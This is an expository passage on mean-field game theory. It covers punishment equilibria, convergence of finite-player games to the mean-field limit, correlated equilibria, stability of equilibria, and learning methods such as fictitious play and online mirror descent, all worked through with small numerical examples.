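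The general result behind this is the folk theorem for repeated games. Roughly, if players are patient enough, they can sustain any achievable payoff that is better for everyone than a one-period equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium. Doncel and colleagues conclude that the theorem does not scale to the mean-field limit. They first raised the issue in *Are mean-field games the limits of finite stochastic games?*, which questions the common claim that mean-field games approximate symmetric games with many players.

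A last period seems to remove the problem. In the final period of the contribution game nobody has a reason to contribute, so nobody has one in the period before, and so on back to the start. But this argument depends on the one-period game having a single equilibrium. Doncel and colleagues add a third action, "punish", to a prisoner's dilemma. The costs to a player, who wants them to be low, depend on what the others do:

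| Player's action | Others cooperate | Others defect | Others punish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Defect | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Punish | 0 | 3 | 3 |

"All defect" and "all punish" are both one-period equilibria. The original example is in continuous time, but the idea also works over three discrete periods. Everyone cooperates in the first period and defects in the other two, but if anyone deviates in the first period, everyone punishes in the other two. Following this pattern costs each player 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Defecting in the first period costs about 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, so nobody deviates. Cooperating is never a best response to a fixed flow, so every MFNE costs at least 2 per period, or 6 in total.

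Punishment can deter deviation even when it arrives slowly. In another of their examples, players revise their actions one at a time at random moments, so a deviator still benefits from the cooperation of players who have not yet revised. Future costs are discounted at rate β. Starting from full cooperation, continuing to cooperate costs 1/β, and deviating costs at least about 2/(β(β + 1)) when N is large. For β = 0.5 these are 2 and 2.67, so players keep cooperating. In the mean-field equilibrium everyone switches to defecting, which costs 3.33 from the same starting point.

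### The jump that sustains punishment

Under all these policies, a tiny change in the population completely changes players' behaviour. In the contribution game, players contribute with certainty if the last share was 1 and not at all if it was 1 − 1/N. Doncel and colleagues note that continuity in the population distribution is critical for convergence, as it is in repeated games.

To see why, suppose players react gradually instead. Each contributes with a probability that depends on the last period's share, equals 1 when that share is 1, and falls by at most twice as much as the share does. If one player lapses once, the share falls by 1/N immediately. The expected fall is at most 2/N one period later, 4/N after two periods, and so on until it reaches at most 1. If the player then returns to the common policy, their expected loss in each later period equals the fall in the expected share,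 so the total loss is at most

Σ_{t≥1} γ^t · min(1, 2^t/N).

This bound goes to 0 as N grows, because the collapse takes about log_2 N periods to develop and discounting shrinks the resulting loss. The lapse gains 1 − 2/N. With ten million players the bound is about 0.97, which is less than the gain, so the player benefits from lapsing and the policy is not an equilibrium.

With a million players the bound is about 1.4, so a gradual reaction might still deter a lapse. If behaviour can fall ten times as fast as the share, the bound drops below 1 only at around 10^22 players. A true convergence theorem for continuous policies can therefore still not apply to any real population whose members react sharply.

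### When can players ignore one another?

Economists studied the same problem in repeated games well before mean-field games were named. Green (1980), in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, asked whether firms in a large market could keep prices up by watching one another and retaliating against anyone who undercuts. Green found that a single firm in such a market is not visible enough for this to work unless firms have extraordinarily precise information. Sabourian (1990), in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes*, similarly found that when actions affect a random public outcome, equilibrium play in large games is nearly myopic, meaning that players do almost what they would do if each period were the last.

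Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, describe how a model with a very large finite number of players and a model with a continuum can have radically different equilibria. In one of their examples, a company has 100 shareholders with one share each, and a buyer who gets at least 50 shares can raise the value of a share from 0 to 1. The buyer offers 0.5 per share. If exactly 50 shareholders plan to sell, each of them is decisive, because refusing would make the takeover fail and leave the share worthless. Selling at 0.5 is therefore an equilibrium, and the same holds with a million shareholders. In a continuum nobody is decisive, and if a takeover is certain to succeed, every shareholder prefers to keep a share that will be worth 1.

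Levine and Pesendorfer show that the paradox disappears if players observe actions with noise, provided that the total noise does not fade too quickly as players are added. In the contribution game, suppose each player who means to contribute forgets to do so with probability 1%, independently of the others, and everyone sees only the total number of contributions. A deliberate lapse lowers the total by one. If the others stop contributing when the total falls below some cutoff, the lapse changes their behavior only when the total would otherwise be exactly at the cutoff. The probability of that is at most the probability of the most likely total. The same bound holds for any reaction that depends only on the total.

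A player can lose at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the others' reaction, so the expected loss from a lapse is at most 9 times this probability. The player gains almost 1 from the lapse.

| Players | Probability of the most likely total | Largest expected loss from a lapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Above about 1,300 players, no rule of this kind can keep everyone contributing. As N grows, the noise in the share shrinks like 1/√N, but one player's effect on the share shrinks faster, like 1/N.

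Punishment still sustains cooperation if the noise shrinks faster as N grows. Suppose each player forgets with probability 0.1/N, so that the population has one accident every ten periods on average, whatever its size. Cooperation lasts until the first accident and is worth about 5.4. A deliberate lapse gains 1 and loses about 4.4, so "never again" is still an equilibrium for large N.

Anonymity keeps players from singling out whoever deviated, but it does not by itself prevent cooperation. The contribution game is anonymous and still has the punishment equilibrium, and *A Folk Theorem under Anonymity* separates anonymity from noisy observation and argues that anonymity is not to blame for bad outcomes. Conversely, identifying players does not always sustain cooperation. Levine, Pesendorfer and Drew Fudenberg proved in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* that, with noise, the equilibria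 of a game between one large player and many small ones approach those of the continuum game even when each small player's action is observed separately. Their result requires the number of actions available to the large player to stay bounded.

Uncertainty about the players can have a similar effect. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) suppose that some players may be committed to one action whatever happens. They prove that cooperation fails in large populations if this action always earns more than the population average, even if rewards can target individuals. Not contributing is such an action in the contribution game. If each player has a 1% chance of being a committed non-contributor, a population of 1,000 almost certainly contains at least one, and cooperation under "contribute until anyone stops" then ends after the first period.

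### When finite equilibria do converge

The clearest positive result covers policies that depend only on time and a player's own state, which Doncel and colleagues call local strategies. Let π^N be an ε_N-equilibrium of the N-player game within this class, with ε_N going to 0. Doncel and colleagues prove for continuous-time games that every subsequence of these policies contains a further subsequence that converges to a mean-field equilibrium. With finitely many states, actions and time steps, the discrete-time argument is short. The set of policies is closed and bounded, so some subsequence converges to a policy π. For every alternative π′,

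J^i(π^N | π^N) ≥ J^i(π′ | π^N) − ε_N.

As N grows, the two payoffs approach their mean-field values, and the inequality becomes J(π; ν^π) ≥ J(π′; ν^π). In the contribution game, strategies in this class cannot punish a player for failing to contribute, because the other players cannot see the failure. For every N above 2, the only equilibrium is therefore "never contribute", which is also the MFNE.

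The theorem is stated for subsequences because a game can have several equilibria. In the earlier game where A gives 2x and B gives 1 − x, we could pick the equilibrium "all A" for even N and "all B" for odd N, and the whole sequence would not converge.

The theorem also does not imply that exact finite-player equilibria approach every MFNE. In the game from the previous section, where A's payoff falls once more than half of the players choose it, choosing A with probability 1/2 is an MFNE. With finitely many players, if everyone chooses A with the same positive probability, there is some chance that more than half choose it, so B is strictly better. The only symmetric equilibrium is therefore for everyone to choose B. The MFNE with probability 1/2 is a limit of approximate symmetric equilibria but not of exact symmetric equilibria.

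Convergence is harder to prove if policies may depend on the population. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* studies equilibria whose policies are optimal whatever the time, the player's own state and the population distribution. Players choose their transition probabilities and incur a cost that rises steeply with how fast they change state. If the horizon and time steps are short enough, the mean-field game and the N-player game each have exactly one such equilibrium, and the N-player policies converge uniformly to the mean-field policy. How short they must be does not depend on N. The contribution game violates these assumptions because its horizon is infinite and players can reverse their behaviour between periods at no cost.

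For longer horizons, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume continuity of the policies directly in *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty*. They prove that if N-player equilibria converge uniformly to a policy that is continuous in the population distribution, that policy is a mean-field equilibrium. If the N-player equilibria are equicontinuous, meaning that the same bound on how sharply policies change with the population distribution holds for every N, then a subsequence converges.

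The "Never again" rule shows why the limit has to be continuous. It is the same function of the most recent share for every N, so the sequence converges trivially. But that function jumps at a share of 1, and the limit is not a mean-field equilibrium.

### When the flow is random

Doncel and colleagues point out that when the flow is deterministic, a time-dependent policy can replace any policy that reacts to the population, with the same flow and the same cost. A shock common to all players breaks this equivalence, because no time-dependent policy fixed in advance can prescribe the right actions for every outcome of the shock.

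For example, suppose a single coin toss decides which of two rooms gets 80% of an infinite population, and the other room gets 20%. Each player then stays or switches rooms. A player's payoff is 1 minus the share of players in their room afterwards, less 0.2 if they switched. If players see how full each room is, a quarter of those in the fuller room switch, which leaves shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Players who start in the fuller room get 0.4 and the others get 0.6, an average of 0.44.

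Players who see only their own room can infer only that it is the fuller one with probability 0.8. In equilibrium each player switches with probability 2/9, so some move from the emptier room to the fuller one, and each player's expected payoff is 0.4. A single player who could see the crowd would expect about 0.51. This gain of about 0.11 does not vanish as N grows, unlike the advantage of seeing the crowd in the previous section.

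Liang and colleagues study a flow that is unpredictable for a different reason. Their players know only a set that contains the transition probabilities, and each player maximises the expected total reward under the worst case in that set. The flow therefore cannot be computed in advance even if everyone's policy is known, and each player's policy depends on their own state and the observed distribution.

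In their worked example, players choose an effort u between 0 and 1. A player in state 1 moves to state 2 with a probability within ε of u, and never leaves state 2. If x is the share of players in state 2, the reward is x·u − u²/2 in either state. Since one player's effort doesn't change x and the reward doesn't depend on the player's own state, each player maximises the current reward by choosing u = x. Suppose x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The next share is then 0.5 + 0.5·p, with p between 0.4 and 0.6, so it lies between 0.7 and 0.8. A player who had fixed an effort of 0.7 in advance, based on the worst case, would lose 0.005 if the share turned out to be 0.8. A policy that depends on the observed share avoids this loss.

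Even when policies can depend on the population distribution, players cannot punish a deviation, because one player's deviation leaves the distribution unchanged. Such policies also make existence harder to prove. Liang and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists for every finite N, but whether their mean-field game always has one is an open question, because a best response to a continuous policy may be discontinuous.

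Players can also make the flow random by coordinating on a signal. In the game where A gives payoff 2x and B gives 1 − x, suppose a public coin toss decides whether everyone is told to choose A or B. With more than two players, nobody gains by disobeying, and each player expects 1.5. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow recommendations drawn at random from a joint distribution. As N grows, the share choosing A remains 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the limit is not an MFNE with a fixed flow. In *Correlated equilibria and mean field games*, Campi and Fischer (2020) extend the mean-field definition to cover such limits for simple discrete-time games with finitely many states. They prove that symmetric correlated equilibria of the N-player games lead to these correlated solutions when strategies cannot react to the other players' states, and that each correlated solution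 yields approximate correlated equilibria for finite N.

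## Will a population reach an equilibrium and stay there?

If a policy passes the one-player check, no player gains by leaving it while everyone else keeps to it. A population can still move away from an equilibrium if many players leave at once, or if a small disturbance changes which action is best. It may also never reach one, because the definition does not describe how players come to choose their policies.

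### Groups that leave together

In the earlier coordination game, where A gives 2x and B gives 1 − x if a share x of the players choose A, "all B" is an equilibrium in which each player receives 1. If a share δ of the players move to A together, they each receive 2δ, so they gain if δ > 1/2, and they receive 2 if everyone moves.

A smaller group can tip the population toward A even though its members lose at first. If 40% of the players move to A, they receive 0.8, less than the 1 they received from B. But B now gives only 0.6, so none of them wants to go back alone, and the players still choosing B would rather switch to A.

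Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group can change policies together in a way that benefits every member. "All A" is strong, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game. The equilibrium of the two-room game is not strong, even though it is unique. Suppose a share δ of the players start to move with probability 0.45 instead of 0.4. Each of them then expects

0.4 + 0.005δ,

so any group with a positive share can gain a little. The players outside the group expect 0.4 + 0.01δ, which is twice the gain, so each member would do better to drop out and let the others carry on. If δ = 1, the agreement is the planner's optimum from earlier, and it needs enforcement for the same reason.

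### Small shifts that grow

The equilibrium of the coordination game at x = 1/3 also passes the one-player check. At x = 0.34, however, A yields 0.68 and B yields 0.66, so players have a reason to switch to A, which makes A better still. At x = 0.33, A yields 0.66 and B yields 0.67, so the population drifts towards B. Chance alone can start either shift, because if 10,000 players each choose A with probability 1/3, the share who do typically differs from 1/3 by about 0.005. Exploitability is only about 0.013 at x = 0.34, so a small exploitability does not imply that the population will stay nearby.

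"All B" recovers from any disturbance that leaves fewer than a third of the players on A. Larger disturbances are much less likely in a large population. Suppose each player in "all B" chooses A by mistake with probability 10%. Among ten players, four mistakes at once are enough to tip the group towards A, and the probability of four or more is about 1.3%. Among 100 players, 34 are needed, and the probability of that many or more is less than one in a billion. A large population can therefore stay in the worse equilibrium for a very long time.

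### Best responses that cycle

Players may not reach an equilibrium even when it is unique. In the two-room game, if everyone responds to yesterday's crowd, the population alternates between "all stay" and "all move" forever. Starting close to the equilibrium doesn't help, because at p = 0.39 moving is slightly better, so everyone moves the next day.

Guo and Laurière observed the same behaviour in a simulated concert room, a 15-by-15 grid where players want to be near two attractive spots but dislike crowding. After 1,000 rounds of repeated best response, exploitability was still high and oscillating. The simulation calculated the flow exactly, so sampling noise did not cause the oscillation.

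One remedy is to replace the best response with the softer one that an entropy bonus of weight τ produces. In the two-room game, repeating this response settles down only if τ is at least about 0.5, and then 45% of the players move instead of 40%. Another remedy is damping, where the population moves only a fraction α of the way towards the new response in each round. Guo and Laurière combine the two for a one-shot game with two actions, each of which pays a constant minus β times the share who choose it. They prove that the process converges if α ≤ 1 and

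α < 2 / ( 1 + β/(2τ) ).

The two-room game has β = 1, so with τ = 0.1 the population settles at the softened equilibrium p ≈ 0.417 for any α below 1/3.

Damping works here because congestion pushes the population back towards the equilibrium, but too far. When players want to be where others are, their response pushes the population away from it. Guo and Laurière show that if this effect is strong relative to τ, no positive α makes the middle equilibrium stable. A smaller α only makes the population leave it more slowly.

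### Fictitious play

Exact best responses keep overshooting if α is constant, so the steps have to shrink. In fictitious play, players best respond to the average of all past flows, and the new flow then joins the average with weight 1/k in round k. Starting from "all stay", the two-room game gives:

| Round | Share who move | Average so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
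| 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2/5 |

The average equals the equilibrium value, 0.4, in round 5. Both actions are then equally good, and the next average is 1/2 or 1/3, depending on how players break the tie. To see that the swings die out, let D be k times the average after k rounds, minus 0.4k. A round in which everyone moves adds 0.6 to D and happens only if D ≤ 0. A round in which everyone stays subtracts 0.4 and happens only if D ≥ 0. D therefore stays between −0.4 and 0.6, so the average is within 0.6/k of the equilibrium. After 100 rounds, the average's exploitability is below 0.005.

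The average response converges, but the latest response still jumps between 0 and 1. If the same people played this way every day, they would all be in one room each day, and their average payoff over time would be −0.08, compared with 0.4 in equilibrium. The average describes a real population if a new group of players of the same size joins each round, best responds to the population it finds and then never changes its policy.

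In a game with several time steps, we average the flows and obtain the policy from the averaged flow, as we did for a mixed population. Guo and Laurière caution that this policy may not reproduce the averaged flow if transitions depend on the crowd.

Perrin and colleagues prove convergence for a continuous-time version, in which the average changes smoothly instead of in rounds. They assume that transitions do not depend on the crowd and that rewards satisfy a weak form of the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition, in which the sum may be zero as well as negative. The exploitability φ of the average policy then satisfies

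dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t,

so it falls at least as fast as 1/t. For the version in rounds, which is what a computer runs, they only conjecture a rate, 1/√t. Their experiments with exact best responses came close to 1/t, and those with learned best responses were slower.

In the coordination game, fictitious play also converges, but the limit depends on the starting point. Every later response is B if the first average is below 1/3 and A if it is above 1/3.

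### Online mirror descent

Fictitious play requires a full best response in every round, which is expensive in large games. Online mirror descent avoids this by keeping a running score for each action in each state at each time. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the flow forward under the current policy.
2. Calculate the value Q of each action against this flow, assuming that the player continues with the current policy afterwards.
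3. Add a step size η times Q to the scores, and choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

In the two-room game with η = 1, starting from a 50–50 choice, the share who move is 0.5, 0.450, 0.425, 0.413 and 0.407 in successive rounds, approaching 0.4. The policy converges without averaging, and the error roughly halves in each round. Because scores accumulate over rounds, a small advantage in one round changes the policy only slightly.

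The step size still matters, because above η ≈ 4.2 the policy in the two-room game overshoots and never settles. Making the congestion effect ten times as strong lowers this limit to about 0.4. The concert-room results were also sensitive to step size. With weak congestion and no random movement, mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 had the lowest exploitability of the methods Guo and Laurière tried, about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. With congestion ten times as strong, the same step size left exploitability high, while a step size of 0.01 reduced it to about 0.66.

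An early version by Hadikhanloo (2017), in *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games*, used steps that shrink like 1/n and converges if costs are monotone and convex. Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, applied the method to games with finitely many states and solved examples with hundreds of billions of them. They also prove convergence for the continuous-time version. Their proof tracks H, a distance between the equilibrium policy π̂ and the current policy π that counts each state according to how many players visit it in equilibrium. H changes at the rate

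dH/dt = [ J(π; ν̂) − J(π̂; ν̂) ] + (the Lasry–Lions sum for the flows of π and π̂).

The bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is a best response to its own flow ν̂. The second term is negative if the game is strictly monotone, meaning the sum is below zero for any two different policies. H then keeps falling until the policy reaches the equilibrium.

In the two-room game, the bracket is zero and the sum is −2(p − 0.4)², so the distance falls from every starting point where both actions are in use. For the middle equilibrium of the coordination game, the bracket is also zero, but the sum is +3(x − 1/3)², so the distance grows.

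### Convergence of the latest policy

Some simple games are not strictly monotone. Suppose each player chooses rock, paper or scissors and receives the share of players they beat minus the share who beat them. The only equilibrium is to choose each with probability 1/3, and the Lasry–Lions sum is zero for any two flows. Mirror descent circles this equilibrium at a constant distance in continuous time, and in discrete rounds each step takes it slightly further away. Perrin and colleagues' theorem allows a sum of zero, so the average policy of fictitious play still converges.

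Averaging policies is difficult when neural networks represent them, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their policies. Isobe and colleagues therefore looked for a method whose latest policy converges under weak monotonicity. In each round, their proximal-point method solves a modified game that penalizes players for departing from the previous round's policy. This penalty disappears as the policies stop changing, so the limit is an equilibrium of the original game. A fixed entropy bonus, by contrast, shifts the equilibrium, as with p ≈ 0.417 in the two-room game. The theorem gives no rate for the whole method, but each modified game is easier to solve than the original. Mirror descent solves it exponentially fast, shrinking the remaining distance by a constant factor in every step.

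*Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (Aydın, Başar and Saldi, 2026) gives an explicit convergence rate for the original game. Its algorithm works on occupation measures and doesn't use policies. Each round moves the occupation measure towards higher rewards and pulls it back slightly towards the starting point, which prevents circling. The error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K, so an error ten times smaller takes up to 100 times as many rounds. The result holds even if the game has several equilibria, and the paper constructs a game in which the algorithm does no better than this rate.

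| Method | What converges | Monotonicity needed | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious play, continuous time (Perrin and colleagues) | Average policy | Weak | 1/t |
| Mirror descent, continuous time (Perolat and colleagues) | Latest policy | Strict | None given |
| Mirror descent with a fixed penalty (Isobe and colleagues) | Latest policy, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game | Weak | Exponential |
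| Proximal point (Isobe and colleagues) | Latest policy | Weak | None given |
| Anchored method (Aydın and colleagues) | Latest occupation measure | Weak | 1/√K |

All five results assume that transitions do not depend on the crowd, so none of them covers the epidemic model. They do not contradict the hardness theorems of Yardim and colleagues, which concern games without monotonicity. Work on continuous-time games also relies on monotonicity. *Primal--Dual Kullback--Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026) requires it even for flows that no policy can generate, because the algorithm may pass through such flows.

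### Which equilibria survive when people revise their behaviour

The algorithms above assume that someone can calculate values against a known flow. Evolutionary game theory requires only that each player follows some policy and occasionally gets a chance to revise it with a simple rule, such as copying a player who is doing better. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if the population returns to it after a small share of players change their behaviour.

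Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues apply this approach to games in which players have states and maximise their long-run average reward, in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-time Finite-state Mean Field Games* (2025). They object to the usual definition of a stationary equilibrium, where everyone uses the same randomised policy, because it does not allow one player to revise a policy while the others keep theirs. In their version, players use deterministic policies, which may differ from player to player. In the two-room game, this corresponds to 40% of players always moving and 60% always staying. *Dynamic Population Games* (2021) had already shown, for a related class of games, how to turn stationary equilibria into Nash equilibria of a game without states, so that the older evolutionary theory applies.

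Under imitation, a population can be at rest without being in equilibrium. If everyone in the two-room game stays, no player has a mover to copy. But if a few players try moving, they receive almost 0.8, while the rest receive almost nothing and start to copy them. Pedroso and colleagues prove that every such resting point is unstable, and that a population in which all policies are in use never converges to one.

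An equilibrium is strict if everyone uses the same policy and that policy gives a higher payoff than every alternative. Pedroso and colleagues prove that strict equilibria withstand small disturbances under a wide range of revision rules, so a modeller does not need to know exactly how people revise their policies. Both "all A" and "all B" are strict, so these revisions do not remove the worse equilibrium, although "all B" survives only disturbances involving less than a third of the players.

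For equilibria in which several policies are in use, it helps to look for a potential, a function whose slope is the payoff advantage of one policy over another. Players who switch to better-paying policies push the population uphill, so local maxima of the potential are stable under many revision rules, as *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) notes. The coordination game has the potential

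x² + (1 − x)²/2,

which has peaks at x = 0 and x = 1 and its lowest point at x = 1/3. In the two-room game the potential is 0.8p − p², with a single peak at p = 0.4.

Pedroso and colleagues extend this to games with states. If the potential is concave, as in congestion games, the population approaches the set of equilibria from any starting point and stays as close to it as we like, provided players revise slowly enough. Under imitation, the policies used in equilibrium must also be present at the start. A monotonicity condition on the payoffs of policies gives the same result for a narrower range of revision rules. Revision has to be slow because states take time to adjust to a new policy, and players who revise too quickly respond to a crowd that is still changing. The theorems do not give a bound on how fast players can revise.

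Without such a global condition, an equilibrium can be tested locally. Every unused policy must have a strictly lower payoff than those in use, and when a small share of players switches between the best policies, the payoffs of the policies that gain players must fall on average relative to those of the policies that lose players. In the two-room game, shifting a share w from staying to moving lowers the advantage of moving by 2w, so the equilibrium passes the test. In the coordination game at x = 1/3, shifting a share w from B to A raises the advantage of A by 3w, so the equilibrium fails.

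Pedroso and colleagues simulated two randomly generated games, each with a continuous line of equilibria. In the game where the line passed the test, every simulated population approached it, although the theorem guarantees this only for populations that start nearby. In the other game, populations moved away from the line to different equilibria, no matter how close to it they started or how slowly the players revised.
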